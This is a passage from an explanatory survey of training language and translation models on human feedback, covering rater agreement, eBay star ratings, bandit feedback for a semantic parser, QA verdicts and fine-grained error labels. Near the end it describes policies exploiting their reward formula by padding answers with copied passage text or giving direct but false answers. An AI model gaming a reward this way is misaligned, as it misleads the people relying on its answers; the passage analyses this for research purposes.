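Sixteen students scored the 800 translations one at a time. Fourteen judged them as 400 pairs, choosing the better translation or "no preference". To test whether each student judged consistently, the researchers repeated 100 of the pairs, and the same 200 translations in the scoring task, always in a different section. The students saw no reference translations, because users of a real translation service wouldn't have them.

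### How far the students agreed

The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement among the raters, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. The value is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Alpha | Scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Between students, raw | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between students, after standardising each student's scores | 0.28 | not possible |
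| Between students, without the inconsistent ones | 0.51 (8 of 16 kept) | 0.39 (5 of 14 kept) |
| Between students, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Each student with himself or herself, average | 0.40 | 0.51 |

In the raw data, the students' disagreement was about three quarters of what chance would predict on both tasks. The 0.01 difference between the tasks is not meaningful, especially since the calculation used numerical distance for the scores but only order for the choices.

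Students were more consistent with themselves when comparing pairs than when scoring single translations, perhaps because a second translation gives a rater more information, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Students can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other, since one may always favour the more fluent translation and another the more complete one. Many pairs were also close in quality, and the students said that similar or similarly bad translations were the hardest part of the pairwise task. In the scoring task, they struggled to weigh different types of error and to score long sentences with few but essential mistakes. On a scale where 10 means very easy, they rated the pairwise task 5.7 and the scoring task 4.8.

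The figures people quote are 0.51 and 0.39, which Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) use in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* to argue that the usual assumption is false for machine translation. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) also summarises the result as showing that ratings are more reliable. But the two figures come from different cut-offs, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. A student needed a self-agreement of 0.49 to stay in the scoring group and 0.66 to stay in the pairs group. When the researchers dropped disputed items instead of inconsistent students, pairs were slightly more reliable. The experiment gives no good reason to think that people score less reliably than they compare, and only weak evidence that they score more reliably.

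### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

Standardising replaces each score with its distance from that rater's average, in units of the rater's own spread:

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Suppose a strict student scores three translations 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient one scores them 3, 4 and 5. Their scores differ by two points every time, but they rank the translations in the same order. After standardising, both students' scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so they no longer disagree. Each student's self-agreement stays at 0.40, because the same adjustment applies to both showings of an item.

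Pairs have no such correction because leniency doesn't affect them. A student who adds a point to everything adds it to both translations, so the choice stays the same. Bradley–Terry scores have no zero for the same reason. Standardising removes this source of noise from the scores, which makes 0.28 against 0.24 the fairest comparison in the table. That difference was not significant either; only the difference between the raw and the standardised scores was.

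Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence list two advantages of scores, that developers can standardise them and that they place an output at an absolute level of quality. But standardising removes some of the information about absolute quality. A z of 0 means "average for this rater", and if every translation in the batch were wrong, the least wrong would still get a positive score. Raters also need to judge comparable items, because otherwise standardising corrects for a hard batch as if the rater were strict.

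Standardising works the same way for right-or-wrong labels. If a worker marks 90% of outputs "correct", the standard deviation is 0.3, so "correct" becomes +0.33 and "wrong" becomes −3. This gives the worker's rare "wrong" labels a large weight, which is sensible if the worker is lenient but a mistake if 90% of the outputs really were correct. Standardising can't distinguish these two cases, but the Dawid–Skene model from the previous section can when several workers label the same items.

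### Two reward models

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler trained one reward model on each kind of label. Both models used the same small neural network architecture, which takes the German source and the English translation as input and outputs one number.

For the scores, the researchers standardised each student's ratings, averaged them across students and rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1. They then trained the network by regression, minimising the average of (r − r̂)², where r is the students' score for a translation and r̂ is the network's prediction. For the pairs, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the share of students who preferred each translation.

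There were too few human labels to train a network on their own. The researchers added 90,000 translations of general text, scored automatically against reference translations, and drew about four in five training batches from these. Most of the examples used in training therefore had no human rating, although the abstract describes a reward estimator trained on feedback for 800 translations.

They tested both models on 1,314 new translations by comparing the predicted rewards with the translation edit rate (TER). TER is the number of edits needed to turn an output into the reference, divided by the reference's length. A perfect reward model would rank translations in the opposite order to their TER, giving a rank correlation of −1. The model trained on scores reached −0.22 and the one trained on pairs reached −0.13. When only the consistent students were kept, the first correlation became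 −0.23 and the second stayed at −0.13. These correlations are all weak, and they don't measure how well either model predicts students' judgments, because no student judged the test translations.

The regression model also did better when the researchers simulated the students' judgments with automatic scores computed from the references (−0.26 against −0.13), so inconsistent human judgments can't explain that gap. One likely cause is that the simulation turned scores into preferences by applying the sigmoid to the difference between them. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a perfect translation beats a worthless one with a probability of only 0.73, and a gap of 0.2 gives 0.55, close to the 0.5 that means no preference. If the 90,000 extra translations went through the same formula, most of the pairwise model's training used these weak preferences, even when students supplied the rest. The pairwise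 model also had 400 judged pairs to learn from, while the regression model had 800 judged translations.

### What the training achieved

The researchers then used each reward model to adapt the general-purpose translator to TED talks. The translator produced five samples for every source sentence, and the policy gradient used their predicted rewards minus a running average. The researchers made the sampling favour translations to which the translator already assigned high probability, which serves much the same purpose as a KL penalty.

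They measured the results mainly with BLEU, a standard automatic score for translation:

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also appear in a human reference translation, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to p₄. B penalizes output shorter than the reference. If 60% of the single words match, 35% of the two-word sequences, 22% of the three-word sequences and 14% of the four-word sequences, BLEU is about 28. A correct translation that uses different words from the reference scores poorly.

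| Training signal | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0 |
| Students' scores used directly as rewards | 27.5 |
| Reward model from students' pairs | 27.8 |
| Reward model from students' scores | 28.1 |
| Reward computed from references for every sample | 32.5 |

Training on scores raised the result by 1.1 points, from 27.0 to 28.1, and training on pairs raised it by 0.8. A gain of 1.1 points corresponds to every match rate rising by about 4% of its value, for example from 60% of the words matching to 62.4%. Ordinary supervised training on human translations of TED talks would have gained up to 7 points, and the gain from the students' scores was about a sixth of that maximum. This gain is respectable for 800 rated translations, but the change in the output is small.

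Training on scores beat training on pairs by 0.3 points. The gap was 0.4 with simulated labels, so the pairwise model was at a disadvantage even without the students. More encouragingly, the reward model trained on simulated scores reached 28.2, only 0.1 above the one trained on the students' scores. Dropping the inconsistent students brought no further improvement.

Nobody read the translations after training to check whether they were better. The study used only BLEU and two other automatic comparisons with references. BLEU can rise without readers noticing an improvement. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, mentions a system whose BLEU gains from reinforcement learning did not show up when people evaluated it.

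### Star ratings from eBay shoppers

The student experiment was partly a response to a much larger one that had failed. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used ratings that eBay had collected from visitors to its Spanish site. A shopper could hover over a translated product title to see the English original and then give the translation one to five stars. eBay didn't explain what the stars meant. The data contained 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and more than half of the titles averaged five stars.

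These shoppers are much closer to an open crowd than the students were, and training on their ratings didn't improve the translation model. The starting model scored 28.38 BLEU. Training on the ratings gave 28.19, and so did training on the same ratings shuffled at random among the titles. A more elaborate method added a reward model to estimate scores for new translations, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with real ratings. Training with this method raised the predicted reward but left BLEU almost unchanged at 28.41, because the reward model greatly overrated translations with major faults.

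BLEU rose to 34.47 when the researchers ignored the star ratings and treated every logged translation as a correct example to imitate. Imitating only the five-star translations gave 34.35, and imitating a random selection of the same size gave 34.16. The three scores did not differ significantly. The model benefited from training on product titles, regardless of how shoppers rated the translations.

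To find out what was wrong with the ratings, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the titles. The experts' average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave one star to a translated title for bean seeds that the experts rated 4.66. The experts also hardly agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.12 (kappa, like alpha, is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement). Three more experts then answered yes or no when asked whether they agreed with a shopper's rating, and their kappa was 0.45. This fits the idea that people find choosing between two answers easier than rating on a scale, although the question, the titles and the experts had all changed.

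The proposed explanation is that shoppers were often rating something other than the translation. They may have been rating the photograph, the product or their purchase experience, and some may have clicked out of mischief. Product titles are also hard to judge because most are strings of keywords. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler blame the ratings rather than the algorithm because the same training methods had worked on simulated ratings in the same domain.

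The five-point scale can't be the whole problem, because the students used one too. They had a clearer task and no purchase to be annoyed about. There were also more of them per item. If one rater's scores have reliability a, the average of k raters has a reliability of about

k·a / (1 + (k − 1)·a)

provided that their errors are independent. With the students' standardised alpha of 0.28, the average of sixteen raters comes to 0.86. The eBay titles had about two ratings each, and two raters *as good as the students* would reach 0.44. Collecting 148,000 ratings was less useful than it sounds when they were spread so thinly, though a hundred shoppers per title would not have helped if they were all rating the photograph.

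### Whether the students' ratings caused the gain

Unlike the eBay study, the student study had no run with shuffled ratings. A result published a year later made that omission more of a problem. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English translator with BLEU as the reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72. They attribute this to the model mostly sampling words to which it already assigns high probability. Rewarding all of them makes those words even more probable, which can raise BLEU without the model learning anything about quality.

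This objection has less force against the student study than it first appears. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler subtracted a running average from the reward, so a constant reward would soon have stopped changing the model. They were also adapting a model to a new kind of text, while Choshen and colleagues kept theirs on the kind it had already been trained on. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this makes a large difference. When they adapted a German–English model from general text to TED talks, a BLEU reward with an average baseline raised the score from 20.35 to 24.53, while a constant reward raised it by at most 0.09. On familiar text, their best method gained only about half a point.

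All the rewards in that reply were simulated. The reply makes it likely that the reward produced the gain in the student study, but the students supplied only part of the reward model's training data. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler report no run with a reward model trained on the 90,000 automatic scores alone, so we can't tell how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the students.

### Newer translators and newer tests

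The training results are the most dated part of the 2018 study. The translator was a recurrent network with a single-layer decoder, and the reward model had learned little about language before it was trained on the ratings. Developers now build both from large pretrained models, which may learn far more easily from pairwise comparisons. A lead of 0.3 BLEU points on one language pair doesn't show which signal works better for these models. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also argues for numerical labels, but for training language models.

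The findings about people should last longer, but the translations they judge have changed. The 2018 translations contained errors that any bilingual student could spot, such as "multi-tent communities" for multicellular ones. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored translations from 2025 systems. They gave two of the systems higher average scores than a human translation, however many translations they saw at once. The remaining errors are subtler, and thirty students might miss many of them.

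Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) revisited agreement with professional translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The same three people judged each translation in three ways: marking its errors on its own, marking errors in two translations side by side, and simply choosing the better of two. Song and colleagues converted every result to "A is better", "B is better" or "equal" before calculating alpha, which makes the comparison cleaner than the one from 2018.

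| Alpha | Errors marked singly | Errors marked side by side | Better one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Again, choosing the better of two translations produced hardly more agreement than judging each one alone, even though Song and colleagues used systems of similar quality, where a direct comparison ought to help most. Choosing did cost about a third less. Letting translators see both versions while they marked errors in each helped more. When two English–German translations shared an error, translators marked it consistently 79% of the time if they saw the translations side by side and 45% of the time if they saw them separately.

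Zouhar and colleagues had translators mark errors and score each translation separately from 0 to 100, with up to four on the screen. When translators saw one English–Japanese translation at a time, two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average. When they saw three, the difference fell to 17 points and the time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54. Agreement improved less with two or four translations, and translators did not become more consistent with themselves. A separate trial showed one translation at a time but gave translators better instructions, a tutorial and a coarser scale with a description for each range. These changes cut the difference from 15.9 points to 13.4, nearly as large an improvement as showing three translations brought.

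Neither of these later studies trained a model on its judgments, so they are relevant to the agreement figures but don't test the BLEU results. They do suggest that raters can benefit from comparing translations while still giving absolute scores. Collecting scores also lets a developer use either training method, since scores can be converted into pairwise choices but choices alone can't be converted back into scores. *Remedy* (2025) describes a reward model for translation that learns from pairs made out of absolute human ratings, with a threshold of 25 points out of 100 because smaller gaps may not reflect a real difference in quality.

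## Short answers and database queries marked right or wrong

The students who rated translations had to weigh fluency against meaning, and they often disagreed. A database query gives a judge less to weigh, because it either asks for what the user wanted or it doesn't. Lawrence and Riezler (2018) trained on verdicts of this kind in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*. Their model was a semantic parser, which turns a question in ordinary English into a query that a database can run. People saw one query for each question, marked its parts right or wrong, and never supplied the right query. (Researchers call this "bandit feedback", after one-armed bandit slot machines: a gambler learns what the chosen machine pays and nothing about the others.)

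### Showing a query to people who cannot read it

The database was OpenStreetMap, a map of the world that volunteers maintain. They describe places with tags such as "tourism: hotel". A question about the number of railway stations in the west of Paris becomes

query(west(area(keyval('name','Paris')), nwr(keyval('railway','station'))), qtype(count))

Few people can check a database query, and checking its answer is no easier. The map listed 951 hotels in Paris, too many for a worker to count. The workshop version of the study, *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* (2018), adds that a user who asks about hotels and gets a number can't tell whether the parser counted restaurants instead.

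Lawrence and Riezler therefore wrote a program that turns each query into a short list of statements of up to eight types: the town, a reference point, the kind of place, the kind of question, nearness, a restriction to the closest place, distance and compass direction. Users clicked "Yes" or "No" to show whether each piece of information was in the question, and could hover over an unfamiliar tag to read a description. One form showed the question "how many towns north of Heidelberg" with the statement "Cardinal Direction: South". Anyone can spot that error without having seen a query before.

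The program then traced each statement back to the tokens that had produced it. Tokens that had produced a statement marked "No" got a reward of 0, and all the others got 1. In the Heidelberg example, the token for "south" should get 0, while the tokens for the city, the kind of place and the request for a count should get 1.

The form lists only what the query contains, so it doesn't show what the parser left out. If someone asks for the closest florist and the parser leaves out "closest", the user can truthfully click "Yes" for every statement, and the wrong query counts as fully correct.

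### Learning from a log with one output per question

Lawrence and Riezler could not collect new rewards after each update. They had only a fixed log of questions x_t, each with the single query y_t that the original parser produced and a reward r_t. As the parser changes during training, it starts to assign higher probability to other queries, which nobody has judged.

The usual remedy is to weight each reward by the ratio of new to old probability, as PPO does, so that outputs the old model rarely tried count for more. This works only if the old model sampled its outputs at random. The original parser always gave its most likely query, as a commercial product might, so the log contains no information about the alternatives. Without that correction, the objective to maximise is

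plain objective = (1/n) Σ r_t · π(y_t | x_t)

Each reward counts in proportion to the probability that the current parser gives the logged query. The weakness of this objective is that training can raise it by making all the logged queries more probable, wrong ones included. The parser then overfits to the choices of the old parser. The correction divides by the total probability of the logged queries:

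reweighted objective = Σ r_t · π(y_t | x_t) / Σ π(y_t | x_t)

Suppose the log holds one right query with reward 1 and one wrong query with reward 0.

| Probability of the right query, of the wrong query | Plain objective | Reweighted objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 (before training) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The plain objective has the same value for the last two rows, but the reweighted one rises only if the right query becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. This is because the gradient of the ratio weights each logged query by r_t − R, where R is the current value of the objective. R acts as a baseline, so training also lowers the probability of wrong queries. However, the ratio doesn't depend on the overall level of the probabilities, so 0.09 and 0.03 would also score 0.75.

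The denominator covers the whole log, but the network learned from batches of 80 queries. Recomputing the denominator after every batch would have added about 5.5 hours to each pass through the large simulated log, so Lawrence and Riezler computed it from slightly older parameters and refreshed it four times per pass. A denominator that stays fixed during an update only rescales the gradient, so the baseline disappears and training no longer lowers the probability of wrong queries. Lawrence and Riezler acknowledge that the shortcut loses its formal justification, but they defend it by its results.

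For the token-level rewards, they replaced the probability of the whole query with a sum over its tokens:

(1/n) Σ_t Σ_j r_tj · log π(token j | question, earlier tokens)

With rewards of 1 and 0, the parser learns to imitate the approved tokens and ignores the rest, so a "No" doesn't directly teach it to avoid a token. Unlike whole-query rewards, token-level rewards let the parser learn from the good parts of a bad query.

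### What 995 judged queries achieved

The original parser was a recurrent network trained on 2,000 questions with their correct queries. Lawrence and Riezler ran it on 1,000 more questions and discarded five invalid queries. Nine recruited users judged the remaining 995, one user per query, so there were no labels to combine and no way to measure agreement. They took 16.4 seconds per query on average, about four and a half hours in total, and finished 728 of the forms in under ten seconds each. They approved every statement for 531 queries.

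The test used 2,000 other questions and measured F1, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share answered correctly among those for which the query returned anything. The researchers also simulated a larger log of 22,765 queries by comparing each token with the token in the same position in the true query.

| Training after the original parser | F1, 995 human-judged queries | F1, 22,765 simulated judgments |
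|---|---|---|
| None | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Imitating only fully approved queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Whole-query rewards, plain | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Whole-query rewards, reweighted | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Token rewards | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Token rewards, reweighted | 58.44 | 64.41 |

With human judgments, the best method gained one point. It significantly outperformed the original parser and imitation of the approved queries, but not plain whole-query rewards. The evidence for token-level rewards therefore comes mostly from the simulation, where they significantly outperformed every whole-query method. Reweighting did not improve results with whole-query rewards from people, and the further gain from adding it to token rewards was not significant in either column.

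At the users' pace, judging the larger log would take about 104 hours. It is less certain that their judgments would also bring the seven-point gain, since the simulated judge made no mistakes and could penalise omissions that the form hides. Users fully approved 53% of their queries, but only 46% of the simulated log matched the true queries exactly. Some of the difference may come from queries that were written differently but meant the same, and some from wrong queries that users approved. Lawrence and Riezler also had the true queries for the human-judged questions, but they report no check of the users' marks against them.

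The parser also learned much less from right-or-wrong marks than it would have from correct queries. In a separate experiment, a parser whose training data included 15,000 automatically generated questions with correct queries reached 79.17 on a similar test set. It scored nearly 15 points higher than the best parser trained on simulated marks, and it used fewer examples.

Lawrence and Riezler examined the test queries that training on human judgments had fixed and found that 90% of the errors had been wrong map tags. For a question about the closest florist in Manchester, the original parser searched for "landuse: retail" and the new one for "shop: florist". No user had typed in the right tag. The parser had probably written it for another question, and approval of that query made the tag more likely for the florist question. The gain was small because every query in the log was already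 the parser's first choice, so the log contained no solution that the parser had yet to find.

### Film questions on Mechanical Turk

In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues at Facebook trained a small model to answer questions about films. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the questions and short replies to the model's answers, which they could check against the correct ones. The researchers set the numerical rewards by comparing the model's answers with the known ones, so no worker's verdict served directly as a reward.

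The starting model had learned from 1,000 questions with correct answers. It then answered 10,000 more, and the researchers tried two ways of training it on the workers' responses. Reward-based imitation trained the model to repeat only the answers that received a reward of 1. Forward prediction trained it to predict the worker's written reply, which can help because a reply such as "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton" contains the right answer.

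| What the model learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 questions with correct answers (start) | 0.333 |
| Start, plus right-or-wrong rewards | 0.375 |
| Start, plus workers' written replies | 0.358 |
| Start, plus rewards and workers' replies | 0.441 |
| Start, plus rewards and scripted "right" or "wrong" replies | 0.408 |
| Start, plus rewards and scripted replies that correct wrong answers | 0.494 |
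| 10,000 questions with correct answers, no feedback | 0.476 |

Rewards alone added about four points from 10,000 answers. The two rows with scripted replies differ only in whether the teacher supplies the answer after a mistake, so they give the clearest measure of what a verdict of right or wrong alone lacks. Supplying the answer added 8.6 points.

### What a bare "wrong" leaves out

Marking an answer "wrong" rules out only that answer, so it usually gives less information than marking one "right". If a question has only two possible answers, either verdict identifies the correct one. But in extractive question answering, where the model answers by selecting a stretch of a given text, a passage of 100 words contains 5,050 possible stretches, and one "wrong" leaves 5,049. Even ruling out the model's most probable answer can leave the correct one unlikely. If the model gives the first a probability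 of 0.5 and the second 0.01, eliminating the first and rescaling the rest raises the correct answer's probability only to 0.02.

A model that learns by imitating its approved answers learns much faster if it is often right. Lawrence and Riezler's parser received full approval on more than half of its queries. At a 5% success rate, the same 995 judgments would have yielded only about 50 approved queries to imitate.

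A model does not have to start out accurate if wrong guesses do little harm. In one of Li, Miller and colleagues' simulations, an untrained model answered questions about which room a character was in. It reached 74% accuracy after the first round of training and 98% after the sixth, although the scripted teacher withheld half of the rewards for right answers. A random guess has a fair chance of being right when there are only a few rooms. When the model updated after small batches, it could get stuck on a few answers unless it guessed at random some of the time. Random guesses do no harm with a simulated teacher, but people who use a product to find something out would have to put up with them.

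In *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning*, Campos, Cho and colleagues (2020) describe a system designed to give different answers to the same question over time and receive a right-or-wrong verdict on each. Because the answers vary, the method can use importance sampling, a correction that was not possible with Lawrence and Riezler's log. A program generated the verdicts in this study too.

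*Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering* (Gao, Choi and Artzi, 2022) also used simulated verdicts as the reward. The models started with only 64 or 1,024 correct examples and updated as rewards arrived. Of the six datasets tested, those built from Wikipedia showed consistent gains. According to the researchers' poster, weaker starting models gained more. This fits the arithmetic above. A weak model earns fewer approvals but has more left to learn, so it can still gain more if it is sometimes right. The simulated user never misjudged an answer, so real verdicts would probably help less.

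Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, had real users ask questions they wanted answered, see the model's answers and give feedback on them. The researchers then updated the model, deployed it again and repeated the process. Over thousands of interactions, the model improved from round to round, whether it started with little training data or more, and it could adapt to a new subject area. Of the question-answering studies, this one is closest to the pure form of the signal, because the people giving feedback had asked the questions themselves. However, someone who needs to ask a question often can't tell if the answer is right unless the passage that contains it is on the screen.

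None of these experiments included a preference baseline, so they can't show whether the models would have learned more from verdicts or from comparisons. Comparisons have a drawback for short answers, though, because the judge has to read two answers, and often both are right or both are wrong. If a model is right a third of the time and gives two independent answers to a question, both are wrong in 44% of cases and both are right in 11%. Only the remaining 44% of pairs contain a right answer and a wrong one.

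### Using verdicts to rank answers

Some developers of chat assistants train directly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which has problems described in a later section. Others leave the answering model unchanged and use feedback to train a second model that reorders its candidate answers.

*Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering Systems Post-Deployment* (Li, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) used crowd ratings to rerank answers to questions about Covid-19, which were passages from public health websites. Three Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test rated each answer on a four-level scale from "bad" to "excellent" and explained their ratings. Each judgment cost $0.40. The reranker learned to predict how the ratings would split, which preserved the workers' disagreement better than a majority vote would. The system then added the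 predicted probability of "excellent" to the original model's score for each candidate answer.

A reranker trained on the feedback raised the share of questions with the right passage in first place from 64.75% to 66.59%. Part of that gain came from adding a second model, since a reranker trained on the original question–answer pairs reached 65.98%, which was not significantly lower. Training on both kinds of data gave 67.97%, significantly better than either alone. The feedback also improved a stronger answering model that the workers had never seen, from 67.42% to 69.12%, which was significantly better than the result from the reranker without feedback.

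The same study tested whether explanations help people judge answers. New workers matched the original rating 69% of the time without an explanation, 88% with a human-written one, and 82% with a machine-written one. But the human explanations came with the original ratings, and many of them stated the verdict ("This does not answer the question"), so it is unclear whether the new workers judged better or just repeated what they read.

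*Pistis-RAG* (2024) also trains a ranking model on simulated feedback, but uses it to choose material for a language model to draw on. Generating the feedback took about two years of computing time on a single graphics processor. The final training set had 10 million labelled examples, roughly a thousand times as many as Li, Sharma and colleagues collected from people.

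## False sentences marked in long answers

Unlike the question-answering experiments in the previous section, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) included a preference baseline. The researchers paid the same Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to mark errors in long answers and to choose between such answers, then trained a language model on each kind of label. The two tasks took equally long, but the training runs differed in more than the labels, which makes the result harder to interpret.

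### One group of workers, two tasks

The questions came from ASQA, a collection of factual questions with more than one reasonable reading. For example, "Who was prime minister of Canada in 1920?" could refer to Robert Borden or to Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him that year. The model received each question with relevant Wikipedia passages and had to answer in a few sentences. Wu and colleagues first trained T5-large, a small model, to imitate 1,000 human-written answers. It then answered 2,853 more training questions for the workers to judge.

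The researchers reviewed about 70 attempts at a qualification test and chose 15 workers. They checked the labels throughout and sent the workers comments. The workers came from an open marketplace, but 15 screened and supervised people are closer to a small trained team than to a crowd.

Each worker saw the question, the passages, the model's answer and a human-written answer. The human-written answer was there to help workers interpret an ambiguous question as its writer had meant it. The instructions told workers to check facts against the passages alone. A sentence was therefore correct if the passages supported it, and a true statement missing from them counted as an error unless it was common sense.

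Workers marked three kinds of error:

- stretches of text that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent
- stretches that contradicted the passages or that nobody could verify from them
- information missing from the answer as a whole

Irrelevance took precedence, so workers marked an irrelevant falsehood as irrelevant and not as false. They also rewrote each answer to correct its errors.

For the preference labels, the workers compared four answers to each question in all six pairs, with ties allowed. Each task took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65 on average. Writing a good answer takes about 15 minutes.

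### From highlighted text to sentence labels

Two workers marked errors in the same 300 answers. They seldom highlighted exactly the same words, since one person may mark a wrong year and another the whole clause around it, but they agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore labelled a whole sentence false if any part of it was highlighted. To label irrelevance, they split sentences at commas and semicolons, and the workers agreed on 83% of these smaller units. For 85% of answers, the workers agreed on whether anything was missing.

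These raw percentages include agreement by chance. About a third of the sentences in the factuality training data contained an error. Two people who each marked a third of sentences at random would agree on 56% of them, so 92% is high. The figure for missing information is less impressive, because 75% of answers were incomplete, and random marking at that rate would produce 63% agreement. The researchers report that workers agreed less often when choosing between answers, which they attribute to the vaguer criteria.

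### Three reward models and one formula

The factuality model takes the question, the passages and the answer as input, and predicts "error" or "no error" for each sentence. It was trained on 1,600 sentences with errors and 3,411 without. Its reward is +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error", so a sentence that barely passes gets the same reward as one that is certainly right. The relevance model works the same way on the smaller units, but without the passages as input.

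Wu and colleagues trained the completeness model on pairs of answers, with the Bradley–Terry loss. The workers had not compared answers for completeness, so the researchers built 6,821 pairs using the workers' rewritten answers. They identified the passage sentences that each rewritten answer drew on, and those that four answers sampled from the language model drew on. In each pair of sampled answers, they counted the one whose passage sentences overlapped more with those of the rewritten answer as more complete.

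During training, the policy receives for each token t the reward

r_t = Σ_k w_k · R_k(segment ending at t) − β log [ π(token t) / π_ref(token t) ]

Here k runs over the three reward models, and R_k and w_k are the score and weight of model k. A score counts only at the last token of the segment the model judges, and all other tokens receive just the KL penalty. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

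To illustrate the method, Wu and colleagues use a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes and an answer of two sentences. Neither sentence contains a comma, so each also counts as one unit for relevance. With a completeness score of 1, the rewards before the KL penalty are:

| Sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water takes longer to boil high up (false) | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
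| Water boils at a lower temperature there (true) | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

The whole answer earns 0.9. If the opening sentence had been true, it would have earned 0.8 instead of −0.2, and the total would have been 1.9. A dense reward assigns this difference to the opening sentence. A single reward at the end could give the same totals, but PPO would then need many samples to identify which sentence lowered the total.

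The formula can also reward padding. A true but irrelevant sentence without commas gets −0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality, a net gain of 0.2. The gain falls to 0.1 if the relevance weight is 0.4 and rises to 0.3 if the weight is 0.2. In the researchers' tests, answers were 46% longer with a weight of 0.2 than with 0.4, and the share of sentences that the factuality model passed was 0.860 rather than 0.760. The longest answers copied a lot from the passages. Copying raises this share without correcting anything. For example, an answer with one false sentence and one true one scores 0.5, and adding two copied sentences raises the score to 0.75.

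### Error labels against preferences

Wu and colleagues used PPO to train one policy on the three rewards and another on a reward model fitted to 14,981 preference pairs. They scored both policies on 948 test questions. The relevance and factuality columns give the share of segments in which the corresponding reward model detected no error. The completeness column gives an average score with no fixed zero.

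| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human-written answers (start) | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Start, plus preferences | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Start, plus error labels | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |
| All the human-written training answers, no feedback | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |

By this measure, training on preferences removed about an eighth of the false sentences, and training on error labels removed about a quarter. Training on preferences also made the answers less relevant than before. Both kinds of feedback improved factuality more than training on all the human-written answers did, even though those answers took much longer to produce.

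The automatic scores favour the policy trained on error labels because they come from the reward models it was trained against, so the human evaluation matters more. The same group of workers marked errors in answers to 200 test questions, and they also found the fewest factual errors in this policy's answers. They judged its answers more complete than those of the preference-trained policy in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. This confirms that the policy learned what these workers mark as an error, but other judges might mark different errors.

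The difference in overall quality was smaller. Across 200 questions, workers preferred the policy trained on error labels 61 times (30.5%), preferred the other 49 times (24.5%), and called 90 (45%) a tie. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance nearly 30% of the time. The result is still notable because the other policy had been trained on overall preference, which is what this comparison measured.

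The preference reward model was weak, predicting the workers' choices with 57.2% accuracy when guessing gives 50%. The factuality model was right on 77.8% of sentences, but its task was different. If about two thirds of the test sentences were free of errors, as in the training data, a model that always answered "no error" would score about 68%. The completeness model's 70.9% is a closer comparison because that model also chose between two answers. However, a formula generated its pairs, and a formula is easier to predict than people weighing several kinds of error at once.

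### Training without the factuality reward

The researchers also removed one reward model at a time and scored the results on the development questions. Without the factuality reward, the factuality score fell from 0.825 to 0.640, below the policy's starting score of 0.735. Relevance rose from 0.516 to 0.716, and the answers became about 23% shorter.

The policy had learned to answer directly without using the passages. A reward for relevance encourages direct answers whether or not they are true. When asked what it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, the policy answered $2 billion, which in the passages is the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation, towing and scrapping. More than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked were in direct answers like this one rather than in the background information around them.

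In this run the policy was not trained to score well on the factuality model, so the fall to 0.640 is more trustworthy than the rise to 0.825. The fall is good evidence that the factuality labels had a large effect on a policy that was also trained for relevance and completeness, but it does not show whether the labels work better than preferences.

### Other differences between the two runs

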